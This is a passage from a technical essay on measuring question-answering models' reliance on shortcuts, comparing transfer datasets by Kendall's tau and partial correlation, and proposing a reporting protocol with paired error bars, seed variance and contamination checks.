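Var(accuracy) = [Σ_i Var(c_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(c_i, c_j)] / N²

If the questions were independent, the second sum would be zero and a large test set would average out most of the noise. On the unstable test sets, the second sum was larger. The same could easily happen with a group of SQuAD questions selected for their distant answers. If one run relies a little more on word distance, many answers in that group become wrong at once, and the measured gap grows.

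*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports large differences in generalisation among 100 copies of BERT with similar scores on the ordinary test set. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across five seeds (a variance of 12.21). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for one language model, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions.

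The resampling also adds some noise. With 100 samples of 800 questions, each end of a range has a random error of about 0.4 points. The change in reliance between two models has an error of about 0.8 points, unless both models answered the same samples. An increase of 1.1 points for word distance, or 0.9 for shared words, is therefore too small to show that confidence regularisation made BERT rely more on either shortcut. Reliance on word distance did rise in all six confidence-regularised models, but each was compared with the same run of ordinary BERT. If that run had an unusually small gap by chance, all six models would appear to rely on word distance more.

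The gains on Natural Questions are harder to attribute to chance because they range from 3.9 to 7.5 points in six separate runs. If an unusually bad baseline explained them, the resampled models should have gained as well, but five of the six resampled models scored within 1.5 points of the baseline on Natural Questions, and the sixth scored 5.6 points lower.

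## Which transfer datasets reveal shortcut reliance

In the experiments of Mikula and colleagues, the average score on three transfer datasets poorly indicated whether a robustness method had reduced reliance on a shortcut. To find out whether some transfer datasets are better indicators than others, Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten models by their scores on each of five transfer datasets, and again by their measured reliance on shortcuts. The more closely a dataset's ranking matches the ranking by reliance, the better the dataset reveals reliance.

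### Ten models ranked twice

All ten models were trained on SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues chose five of them from the thirty most downloaded question answering models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and trained the other five themselves. Half of the ten are "large" networks and half are the smaller "base" size.

They measured reliance much as Mikula and colleagues had, by splitting SQuAD's validation questions, but they expressed it as a relative drop, so a fall from 80 to 76 EM counts as 5%. They used the five shortcuts that most of the models measurably relied on: word distance, matching names, keyword similarity, shared words and answer length. The table gives EM on three of the datasets and the average reliance. DeBERTa is a newer variant of BERT, and XLM-R is a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

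| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Average reliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large (downloaded) | 89.25 | 47.90 | 62.18 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.87 | 45.22 | 58.36 | 3.93 |
| DeBERTa-Large (downloaded) | 89.25 | 47.98 | 54.24 | 4.07 |
| T5-Large | 86.11 | 46.43 | 67.83 | 4.65 |
| RoBERTa-base (downloaded) | 85.25 | 41.22 | 62.69 | 4.76 |
| XLM-R-Large (downloaded) | 84.66 | 42.29 | 44.14 | 4.83 |
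| XLM-R-base, distilled (downloaded) | 86.19 | 41.65 | 64.64 | 5.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | 84.77 | 39.98 | 62.82 | 5.09 |
| ELECTRA-base | 84.17 | 38.45 | 60.14 | 5.19 |
| BERT-base | 81.00 | 37.32 | 45.88 | 7.15 |

The other transfer datasets were NewsQA, SearchQA and AdversarialQA. (The paper credits the last to Jia and Liang, but the files it links to are Bartolo and colleagues' dataset.)

ELECTRA-Large relies least on shortcuts on average, but it scores highest only on SearchQA. DeBERTa-Large scores highest on AdversarialQA and, by just 0.08 points, on TriviaQA. T5-Large scores highest on NewsQA and Natural Questions, although its average shortcut reliance is 29% higher than ELECTRA-Large's.

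### Kendall's tau

The top place is only one part of a ranking. Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings by going through every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher score also relies less on shortcuts, and discordant if it relies more. For n models,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs. On TriviaQA, five of these are discordant:

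- DeBERTa-Large scores higher than ELECTRA-Large and RoBERTa-Large but relies more on shortcuts than either.
- T5-Large scores higher than RoBERTa-Large but relies more on shortcuts.
- XLM-R-Large and the distilled XLM-R-base both score higher than the downloaded RoBERTa-base but rely more on shortcuts.

Tau is therefore (40 − 5) / 45 = 0.78. For Natural Questions, 20 pairs are discordant, which gives (25 − 20) / 45 = 0.11. The same calculation for every dataset gives the last two columns below. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant.

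| Dataset | Published tau | Discordant pairs | Tau from average reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 5 | 0.78 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 6 | 0.73 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 7 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 5 | 0.76 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 | 0.11 |

The published values differ slightly because Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models on each shortcut and then averaged the five ranks. This method ties T5-Large with DeBERTa-Large and reverses the order of XLM-R-Large and the downloaded RoBERTa-base. Repeating it with a correction for ties reproduces every published value in the table.

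A second table in the paper should repeat the first set of results, but it gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA. The rankings imply 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA. Both discrepancies remain in the final published version.

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that SearchQA and Natural Questions are worse indicators of shortcut reliance than SQuAD's own held-out questions, and that one well-chosen transfer dataset can be a better indicator than an average over several.

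### How much ten models can show

If two rankings of n models are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard error of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For ten models this is 0.25. The values of 0.70 and above are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, while unrelated rankings would often produce values like those for SearchQA and Natural Questions.

The formula doesn't give the error of a difference between two high values, but 0.81 and 0.70 are clearly too close to tell apart. In the published rankings, TriviaQA has four discordant pairs and SQuAD has six. If the models are ranked by average reliance instead of averaged ranks, each dataset has five, and nearly all of TriviaQA's lead disappears. The results for these ten models are therefore not good evidence that TriviaQA scores indicate reliance better than ordinary in-distribution scores do.

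The order of the datasets also depends on which shortcuts are included in the average. Answer length accounts for between 42% and 65% of each model's average reliance, yet people do about as badly as models on SQuAD's long answers. Without answer length, tau is 0.80 for SQuAD, 0.64 for TriviaQA and 0.24 for Natural Questions. Averaging ranks instead gives answer length less weight, but it gives shared words as much weight as any other shortcut, even though no model's reliance on them exceeds 1.6%. Much of the ranking on that shortcut is probably noise.

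SQuAD has an unfair advantage in this comparison because its score and the reliance measure use the same questions. Suppose every model's error rate is 1.5 times as high on distant answers as on near ones. A model with error rates of 15% and 10% has a gap of five points, and a better model with 9% and 6% has a gap of three. The gap shrinks as the model improves even though the ratio stays the same, so some agreement between SQuAD scores and reliance is automatic.

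Štefánik and colleagues also mislabel one column as an average over out-of-distribution datasets, although it includes SQuAD. ELECTRA-Large's published average is 53.3 EM, while its mean on the five transfer datasets is 46.1. Leaving SQuAD out doesn't change the order of the models by mean score, but it moves T5-Large ahead of ELECTRA-Large by averaged ranks, which the published tau uses. Tau for the average then falls from 0.76 to 0.72.

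### Large and small models

Model size may influence both rankings, as it could in Mikula and colleagues' comparison of pretrained networks. On TriviaQA, every large model scores higher than every base model. Large models also rank ahead of base models by average reliance, except that XLM-R-Large ranks behind one base model. To separate size from other differences, the 45 pairs can be split into 25 that compare a large model with a base model and 20 that compare models of the same size.

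| Dataset | Discordant, different sizes (of 25) | Discordant, same size (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 1 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 1 | 6 |
| SQuAD | 3 | 2 |
| SearchQA | 9 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 15 | 5 |

Among models of the same size, Natural Questions is nearly as good a guide as TriviaQA, with only one more discordant pair. Almost all of the difference between the two datasets is in how they rank large models against base models. Comparing a network with and without a robustness method keeps size fixed, so TriviaQA's apparent advantage may not apply.

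It isn't clear why four of the five large models do worse on Natural Questions than most of the base models, but the cause probably isn't that the networks are unsuited to the dataset. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained and tested 20 modeling approaches from 2016 to 2020 on one dataset at a time. The rankings on SQuAD and Natural Questions agreed closely, with a tau of 0.84. Among the ten SQuAD-trained models, tau between SQuAD and Natural Questions scores is only 0.13.

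Part of the contrast comes from the choice of models. The 20 approaches range from early networks without pretraining to ELECTRA, and rankings agree more easily when the differences in quality are large. Liu and colleagues' models had also learned each dataset's conventions before testing, which SQuAD-trained models cannot do. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the passages affects the scores. SearchQA passages contain markers between snippets, and Natural Questions passages contain references within the text, so a score may mostly reflect how well a model handles these.

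SearchQA scores may also reflect where the models came from. The four highest scores all belong to downloaded models, and the names of all five downloaded models indicate that they were trained on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions. If origin does affect the scores, SearchQA is a poor guide to shortcut reliance in this comparison, whatever shortcuts its questions allow.

### Shared shortcuts and the direction of transfer

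To see whether the datasets share shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each one and measured how much the model relied on shortcuts when answering SQuAD's questions. Average reliance was 3.17% after training on SQuAD and similar for AdversarialQA (2.79%), NewsQA (3.09%) and Natural Questions (3.22%). It was much higher for SearchQA (16.21%) and TriviaQA (15.28%), even though TriviaQA is the best dataset for testing by the published tau.

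Most of the high figure for TriviaQA probably comes from the model learning to select short answers. In Mikula and colleagues' tests, answer length accounted for about two thirds of a TriviaQA-trained model's combined gaps.

Correct answers in TriviaQA are usually short, so a SQuAD-trained model that prefers short answers loses almost no accuracy there. TriviaQA scores therefore can't reveal much about this preference. The published tau between TriviaQA scores and reliance on answer length is 0.29, compared with 0.78 for word distance.

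Whether a shortcut is shared therefore depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A transfer dataset reveals a shortcut if the rule that a model learned from the training dataset fails on many of the transfer dataset's questions. Training on the transfer dataset and testing on SQuAD instead shows whether a model learns a rule from the transfer dataset that fails on SQuAD. A dataset can have strong shortcuts of its own and still contain many questions on which SQuAD's shortcuts fail, so it is not surprising that Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how good a dataset is for training and how good it is for testing.

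The pair of training and transfer datasets also matters for each shortcut separately. Wu and colleagues' lexical-overlap model solved a far smaller share of NewsQA than of SQuAD or Natural Questions, so NewsQA should be the better test of a SQuAD-trained model's reliance on overlap. Its scores agree best with reliance on shared words, with a tau of 0.58 compared with 0.11 for Natural Questions. This is weak support, because the gaps for this shortcut are small and there are only ten models.

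Shared shortcuts can't explain why Natural Questions is a worse guide to shortcut reliance than SQuAD's held-out questions in the overall comparison. Even if all of SQuAD's shortcuts worked equally often on both datasets, Natural Questions would have a tau close to SQuAD's 0.70. Its tau is 0.09, so something else must change scores without changing reliance, such as passage format or answer conventions. Data preparation could also matter, because Štefánik and colleagues link to a copy of Natural Questions made for training text-embedding models and don't explain how they adapted it.

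### Partial correlation

Scores on two transfer datasets may agree only because better models do better on both. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, remove this influence with partial correlation. They first fit a curve f_d that predicts the score on transfer dataset d from the in-distribution score. The residual is the part of the score that the curve doesn't predict:

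e_d = score on d − f_d(in-distribution score)

They then correlate the residuals for two transfer datasets:

ρ = corr(e_d1, e_d2)

Each residual is roughly the same as effective robustness. If ρ is high, models that do better than expected on one dataset tend to do so on the other. If ρ is near zero, doing better than expected on one dataset doesn't predict doing so on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues studied natural language inference, not question answering. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, then tested checkpoints from each training run on seven other datasets. Comparing checkpoints of one model removes the influence of model size, which is hard to separate when comparing ten different models.

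The partial correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations also changed with the training dataset and did not become stronger in larger models.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. The task had two labels, and many scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. For example, OPT models trained on 128 MNLI examples scored between 49.9% and 50.9% on WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to. When a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly random, so they can't consistently agree with anything.

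The same calculation works for the ten question answering models, using straight-line fits. XLM-R-Large scores 1.1 points higher on TriviaQA than its SQuAD score predicts, but 12.7 points lower on Natural Questions. Across all ten models, the partial correlation is 0.89 between TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, and −0.23 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Models that did better than expected on TriviaQA thus tended to do better than expected on AdversarialQA, but not on Natural Questions.

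The partial correlation between a transfer score and average reliance, controlling for the SQuAD score, shows whether the transfer score contains information about shortcuts that the SQuAD score lacks. For TriviaQA, the ordinary correlation with average reliance is −0.83, but the partial correlation is +0.13. BERT-base relies on shortcuts far more than the other models and affects this figure considerably, but without it the partial correlation is still only −0.28. With so few models, neither partial correlation can be distinguished from zero. TriviaQA scores may still contain some extra information about reliance, but most of their correlation with it comes from their correlation with SQuAD scores.

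The results of Salaudeen and colleagues suggest preferring datasets without a linear trend between in-distribution and transfer accuracy. This would reverse the order of the datasets and make Natural Questions look like a more promising test than TriviaQA, because across the ten models its scores correlate less with SQuAD scores (0.40, compared with 0.91 for TriviaQA). But a weak trend isn't enough to show that a dataset reveals shortcut reliance, because differences in passage format or answer conventions can also weaken the trend.

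### Choosing and averaging transfer datasets

The published values of tau are therefore a poor basis for recommending datasets. They measure how well scores rank a mixed group of networks. A researcher testing a robustness method needs to know how a change in one network's reliance on the shortcut affects its score, and that effect depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the transfer dataset.

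Before testing any method, researchers can check whether a transfer dataset reveals reliance on a shortcut. They train the baseline on SQuAD, split the transfer dataset's questions by whether the shortcut works, and score the baseline on both groups. The dataset is a useful test of that shortcut if the baseline does clearly worse where the shortcut fails and there are enough such questions. At an exact-match (EM) score of 60, the standard error is 3.1 points on 250 questions and 1.0 on 2,500, so a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed with 250 questions. The questions where the shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons, so human scores on both groups would help explain the gap.

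Average results over several datasets still need this check. Suppose that, on every dataset, a method gains G on questions where the shortcut fails and loses L on questions where it works. If the shortcut works on a share *a* of a dataset's questions, the transfer gain is (1 − a)G − aL. This is linear in *a*, so the average gain over several datasets equals the gain on a single dataset with the average value of *a*.

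The method in the earlier two-group example gains 10 points on questions where the shortcut fails and loses 5 on questions where it works. On a dataset where the shortcut works on 30% of questions, the method gains 5.5 points overall. On four others where the shortcut works on 80%, it loses 2 points each. The average change over all five datasets is −0.5 points, even though the improvement is clear on the one dataset that could reveal it.

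What averaging can reduce is the effect of peculiarities of individual datasets, such as their answer boundaries. If these effects have a standard deviation σ and each pair of datasets has a correlation r, the standard deviation of an average over k datasets is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If the effect on each dataset has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over five datasets has a standard deviation of 1.3 points when the effects are independent but 2.3 when their pairwise correlation is 0.5, so datasets that behave alike add little information. The ten models rank in the same order on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA except for one pair, so reporting both is hardly more informative about these models than reporting one. Boglioni and colleagues' results suggest that such agreement may not hold for other networks or training datasets.

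An average of raw scores also gives the most weight to the datasets on which scores vary most. Among the ten models, EM ranges over 23.7 points on Natural Questions but only 9.3 on NewsQA. Natural Questions, the dataset with the lowest tau, therefore has the most influence on which model has the highest average. Averaging ranks removes this imbalance, but it treats a difference of 0.08 points the same as a difference of 8 points.

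Reporting every dataset separately avoids these problems, though even a single dataset's score is an average over different kinds of questions. Salaudeen and colleagues searched image and comment datasets for groups of examples with a reversed trend. Randomly chosen groups kept the strong positive trend of the whole set, so more random samples from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem. In one dataset, whose test images were sketches, the largest reversed group covered only 6% of the test set.

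*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) similarly warns, based on text classification experiments, that pooled accuracy on other data may hide reliance on shortcuts. It recommends scoring each class separately and running tests that change the suspected cue. For question answering, the closest equivalent is to report scores for the two groups of questions separately, for each shortcut and each transfer dataset.

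Grouping examples by the same shortcut also makes it possible to compare a method's effect across datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best robustness method differs across common benchmarks. It argues that two valid benchmarks should rank methods similarly if a spurious correlation makes both benchmarks similarly difficult. Suppose the baseline loses about eight points on distant answers in both NewsQA and TriviaQA. A method that reduces reliance on word distance should then narrow the gap in both. If it narrows the gap in only one, the improvement is more likely to come from something particular to that dataset.

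## Tuning on the transfer datasets

A transfer test imitates a situation in which nobody knows what questions a model will face after training. This works only if researchers finish the method before they look at its transfer scores. If they try several versions and keep the one that scores highest on NewsQA, that version may just suit NewsQA, and its gain is weak evidence about any other dataset. The versions can differ in the strength of the method, the bias model, or only when training stops.

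### Settings chosen by transfer score

Most robustness methods have a setting for how strongly they act. In Debiased Focal Loss, which Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) proposed in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, the setting is γ:

loss = −(1 − b_c)^γ × log p_c

Here p_c and b_c are the probabilities that the main model and the bias model assign to the correct answer. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training. When b_c = 0.8, an example keeps 4% of its weight at γ = 2 and 0.8% at γ = 3.

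Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on the inference dataset SNLI and tested it on twelve others. They reasoned that these datasets contain SNLI's biases to different degrees and so need different amounts of correction. For each dataset, they tried several correction strengths between 0.4 and 5 and kept the one that scored best on its development set. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points on every dataset except the two versions of MNLI.

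They reported scores on separate test questions, so these gains are not just luck on the tuning questions. But the scores show how well the method works when labelled target examples are used to choose how much correction to apply. As Wu and colleagues point out, the effect on unseen datasets remains unclear. Someone with labelled target examples could also train on them. Fisch and colleagues did this with the development questions of six transfer datasets, and BERT-Large's average F1 rose by 4.6 points. A method tuned separately for each target should have to beat that baseline.

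An experiment on HANS, the inference test set that targets word overlap, gives an idea of how much tuning can add. Ordinary training reached 61.9%, and Debiased Focal Loss with its default γ of 2 reached 69.3%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then tried five values of γ, and the best on HANS itself, γ = 3, reached 72.0%. More than a quarter of the final gain therefore came from choosing γ by its HANS score. They tuned this way only to compare fairly with Clark and colleagues, who had also used test scores to choose their settings.

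Choosing when to stop training can have a similar effect without any robustness method. Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary BERT on MNLI and used 80% of HANS to choose among versions saved during training. The chosen versions averaged 64.3% on the other 20%, compared with 61.6% for versions chosen using MNLI's validation examples. On a set of inference examples about numbers, the same change raised accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2%. If researchers choose the stopping point by transfer score for their method but not for the baseline, they can report a gain of several points even if the method has no effect.

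Mikula and colleagues also tuned on AdversarialQA, one of the three transfer datasets in their results. They used F1 on this dataset to choose the learning rate and training length of their bias models and the strength of Learned-Mixin's entropy penalty. They chose these settings with the model meant to avoid the word-distance shortcut and used the same settings for all the others.

Learned-Mixin and confidence regularisation shared these bias models. When they targeted word distance, they gained 0.9 and 1.4 F1 points on AdversarialQA, respectively. For the other five shortcuts, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.4. Word distance may be easier to correct, but tuning would also produce this pattern. Tuning doesn't explain the much larger gains on Natural Questions, which wasn't used for tuning.

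### Methods that exploit how the test set was made

A method's design can also depend on the test set. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in VQA-CP, a dataset for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The dataset's makers grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned whole groups to either training or testing. As a result, the two answer distributions are roughly inverse, and answers that are common for a type of question in training are rare for it in the test set.

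Suppose 80% of the training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", and 80% of the test questions beginning this way have the answer "no". A program that ignores the image can choose each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its share of the training answers. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no", so it answers "no" 80% of the time. It is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of these test questions, but on only 32% of questions with the same mix of answers as in training.

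Teney, Kafle and colleagues built this program and compared it with trained models. Another of their baselines takes an ordinary model and always discards its top answer. A third, the random-image method, pairs training questions with the wrong images and penalises the model for giving the right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent. The in-distribution column covers all question types, and "other" questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

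| Method | In-distribution | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.4 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary model, first choice rejected | 30.9 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random-image method, strength 12 | 54.2 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | – | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The random-image method had the highest overall test accuracy, 55.4% compared with 38.8% for the ordinary model, but its accuracy on "other" questions hardly changed. It used a strength of 12, which maximised the overall test score. When the researchers trained and tested only on "other" questions, the best strength was 4, which raised test accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.3.

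A third common practice had hidden these losses. To measure in-distribution accuracy, researchers usually trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2, the original dataset, which has more balanced answers, instead of testing the same model. Measured this way, the random-image method at strength 12 lost only 2.7 points, but the model used in the transfer test lost 10.5 points on questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

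The lesson about design applies most directly to text datasets built to defeat a known shortcut. Jia and Liang put their misleading sentence at the end of the passage, so a model could always avoid it by never answering from the last sentence, without reading any better. TriviaQA-CP changes the frequency of answer types much as VQA-CP changes the frequency of answers, and a method could exploit this change by avoiding the types most common in training.

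SQuAD and NewsQA have no such simple relation, and guessing is much less useful when the answer is a span, since even a 137-word passage has 9,453 possible spans. In this respect, extractive questions are more like the "other" questions, on which inverted guessing scored almost zero. But researchers can build in knowledge of a target dataset, as Hazen and colleagues openly did when they weighted training questions by the answer lengths in car manuals. The warning about choosing settings by test score applies fully to text.

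### The MRQA 2019 shared task

The main attempt to prevent tuning on the transfer datasets was a competition, the MRQA 2019 shared task, for which Fisch and colleagues created their common format. They divided 18 datasets into three groups of six. Teams could train only on the first group, which included SQuAD and NewsQA. They received development questions but not test questions for the second group, which included BioASQ and DROP. The third group, which included children's stories, biology textbook paragraphs and transcripts of lectures, was kept secret until the competition ended.

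Ten teams entered, and the organisers ranked them by average F1 on the twelve datasets outside the training group. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, scored 72.5, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT-Large baseline. The table shows F1 for the baseline and five of the entries. ERNIE 2.0 is another pretrained network.

| System | Pretrained network | Training datasets | Known transfer datasets | Hidden transfer datasets |
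|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| Adv. Train | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 57.9 | 66.5 |
| Baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 |

The choice of pretrained network mattered most. HLTC mainly replaced BERT with XLNet, since a more elaborate output layer had not helped, and it beat the baseline by 7.2 points on the twelve datasets. Adv. Train, the entry closest to a robustness method, added a classifier to predict which dataset a question came from based on the model's internal representations, and trained the model to make that prediction harder. This gained 1.9 points with BERT-Base but only 0.4 with BERT-Large.

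Other techniques had smaller or less consistent effects than changing the network. Delphi gained up to 1.5 points on the known transfer datasets by adding training passages without an answer. CLER gained 0.7 points by also training on natural language inference, but this did not improve D-Net's best model. None of the described systems used a bias model, so the competition did not test methods that use one. The systems that did best on the transfer datasets also did best on the training datasets, as with Miller and colleagues' SQuAD models.

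The results give no sign that the leading teams had tuned their systems to the known datasets at the expense of others. Such tuning should have produced larger gains on the known datasets than on the hidden ones. D-Net did gain more on the known datasets, 11.5 points compared with 10.0, but the baseline had scored lower on them, which left more room for improvement. D-Net recovered 27% of the points the baseline had missed on the known datasets and 29% on the hidden ones. The three next-best entries also recovered a slightly larger share on the hidden datasets.

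There is weak evidence that the systems had adapted to particular questions. On the known datasets, D-Net led the baseline by 12.6 points on the development questions, which teams could use for tuning, and by 11.5 points on the test questions. Delphi's lead fell from 11.4 to 9.5 points. The two sets of questions may also have differed in other ways.

A hidden dataset can prevent tuning only once. After the competition, researchers could download all the datasets, and Wu and colleagues, among others, used the six known ones to test new methods. They may not have tuned on these datasets, but the setup no longer prevents it.

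### Differences between training runs

Even without tuning, a transfer gain can come from chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who trained once with a method and once without it could see a large gain on these examples that the method did not cause.

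This is an extreme case, and five of the six main categories in HANS were fairly stable. Question answering scores seem to vary less. Over ten runs of BERT, Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.13 points on SQuAD and 0.57 on adversarial SQuAD with the most damaging sentences. On the adversarial set, the difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.57, or 0.8 points, and would exceed 1.6 points by chance about one time in twenty. Variation may be smaller on ordinary transfer datasets, whose questions are more diverse.

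Choosing the run with the best validation score may barely improve the test score. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the test scores of 1,000 runs of BERT-Base on a paraphrase-detection dataset had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. Yet the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average test score by only 0.09 points. Most of the differences in score between runs depended on which examples were in each set.

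### Sampling error and paired comparison

The choice of test questions adds error even if training is perfectly repeatable. The MRQA test sets have about 1,500 questions for most datasets. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,500) = 0.0126

or about 1.3 points, and the 95% interval is 60 ± 2.5. The smallest hidden datasets have only 219 and 220 questions, for which the standard error is 3.3 points. For comparison, most of Wu and colleagues' average transfer gains were between about 0.4 and 2.4 points.

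Treating two such scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 1.8 points, so even a gain of three points on one dataset could be chance. But both models answer the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the error from the difference on each question instead. Let g be the share of questions that only the new model answers correctly and l the share that only the baseline does. The gain is g − l, and its standard error is

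√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

If the new model corrects 6% of the answers and makes 4% wrong, the score rises from 60 to 62. Both models score the same on the other 90% of questions. A paired calculation then gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval for the gain of 0.4 to 3.6, whereas the unpaired calculation gives an interval of −1.5 to 5.5. With the same 10% disagreement, detecting a true one-point gain with 80% power would take about 7,800 questions.

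Questions about the same passage are not independent, however, because a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Evan Miller shows how to correct for this by grouping questions. In tests with Anthropic models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only 10% on RACE. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE about three. For a paired comparison, let d be a question's difference in score and d̄ the average difference. Then

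standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ_passages (Σ_questions (d − d̄))²)

The inner sum covers the questions about one passage. If most of a passage's differences have the same sign, its sum is large and the error grows.

Choosing the best setting on the test questions inflates its score by an amount that depends on the random error in the scores. Suppose seven settings all perform as well as the baseline, and the difference between any two models' scores has a paired standard error of 0.8 points. If the models' random errors are independent, the best of the seven will appear about 0.8 points better than the baseline on average. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this advantage.

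Such calculations remain uncommon. *evalci* (2026) notes that researchers still largely report language-model evaluations without error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors, when reported, are 40 to 60% too small.

### A reporting protocol

A researcher who wants to use a transfer gain as evidence for a robustness method could proceed as follows:

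1. Before training, divide the transfer datasets into development and final ones, preferably collected in different ways. Make every choice on the development datasets, including the stopping point, and score the final ones once.
2. Tune the baseline as carefully as the method, with the same number of settings and the same stopping rule. Report how many settings each received.
3. Measure in-distribution and transfer scores on the same trained model, using held-out questions from the dataset it was trained on.
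4. Report both scores over a range of strengths for the method. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend checking that the effect changes with the strength, as it should if the method causes it.
5. Train the baseline and the method at least five times each, with random seeds fixed in advance, and report every run. The spread among baseline runs shows what differences arise when, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts it, one is "doing nothing at all".
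6. For each dataset, give the numbers of questions and passages, the paired gain and its standard error with questions grouped by passage.
7. Publish each model's answer to every question, so that others can check the errors and compare the models where a particular shortcut works and where it fails.

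## When the model may already have seen the transfer datasets

The transfer test assumes that a model has not seen the transfer dataset before researchers score it. This was nearly true of BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia but learned to answer questions only from the question answering dataset used to fine-tune it. Large language models are trained on much of the public web, and most question answering datasets are public. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes three ways test questions can get into training text: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from them, and public datasets include their test splits. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-T5's tasks, for example, included SQuAD. Zero-shot models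 may have seen the transfer datasets, which is a reason for caution about their high effective robustness.

### Passages, questions and answer formats

A model may have seen the passage, the question with its answer, or only other questions in the same format. Each kind of exposure can raise a transfer score without making the model less reliant on shortcuts.

If the model has seen the article behind a question, it may answer from memory without using the passage. If it has seen the question with its answer, it can repeat the answer even if it has learned nothing else about the subject. If it has seen only the format, it still has to find the answer, but it has already learned how much text to mark, as Hazen and colleagues' model had after a few questions about the car manual.

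A transfer gain compares two models that usually share the same pretraining, so it might seem that earlier exposure cancels out. It doesn't if the training method changes how well the model recalls what it has seen. Let *k* be the share of questions a model answers correctly from memory, and *r* its accuracy on the rest, where it has to read. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × r

With *k* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.50, accuracy is 0.65. If training raises only *k*, to 0.45, accuracy rises by 7.5 points. If it raises only *r*, to 0.60, accuracy rises by 7 points. The gains are similar in size, though only the second comes from better reading.

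Memory can also hide an improvement. At k = 0.90, the same ten-point rise in *r* adds only one point to the score.

### Repeated questions within a dataset

The first detailed measurements were of overlap between the training and test parts of the same dataset. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA that include no passage with the question. A system must either search for a passage or answer from memory (closed-book answering).

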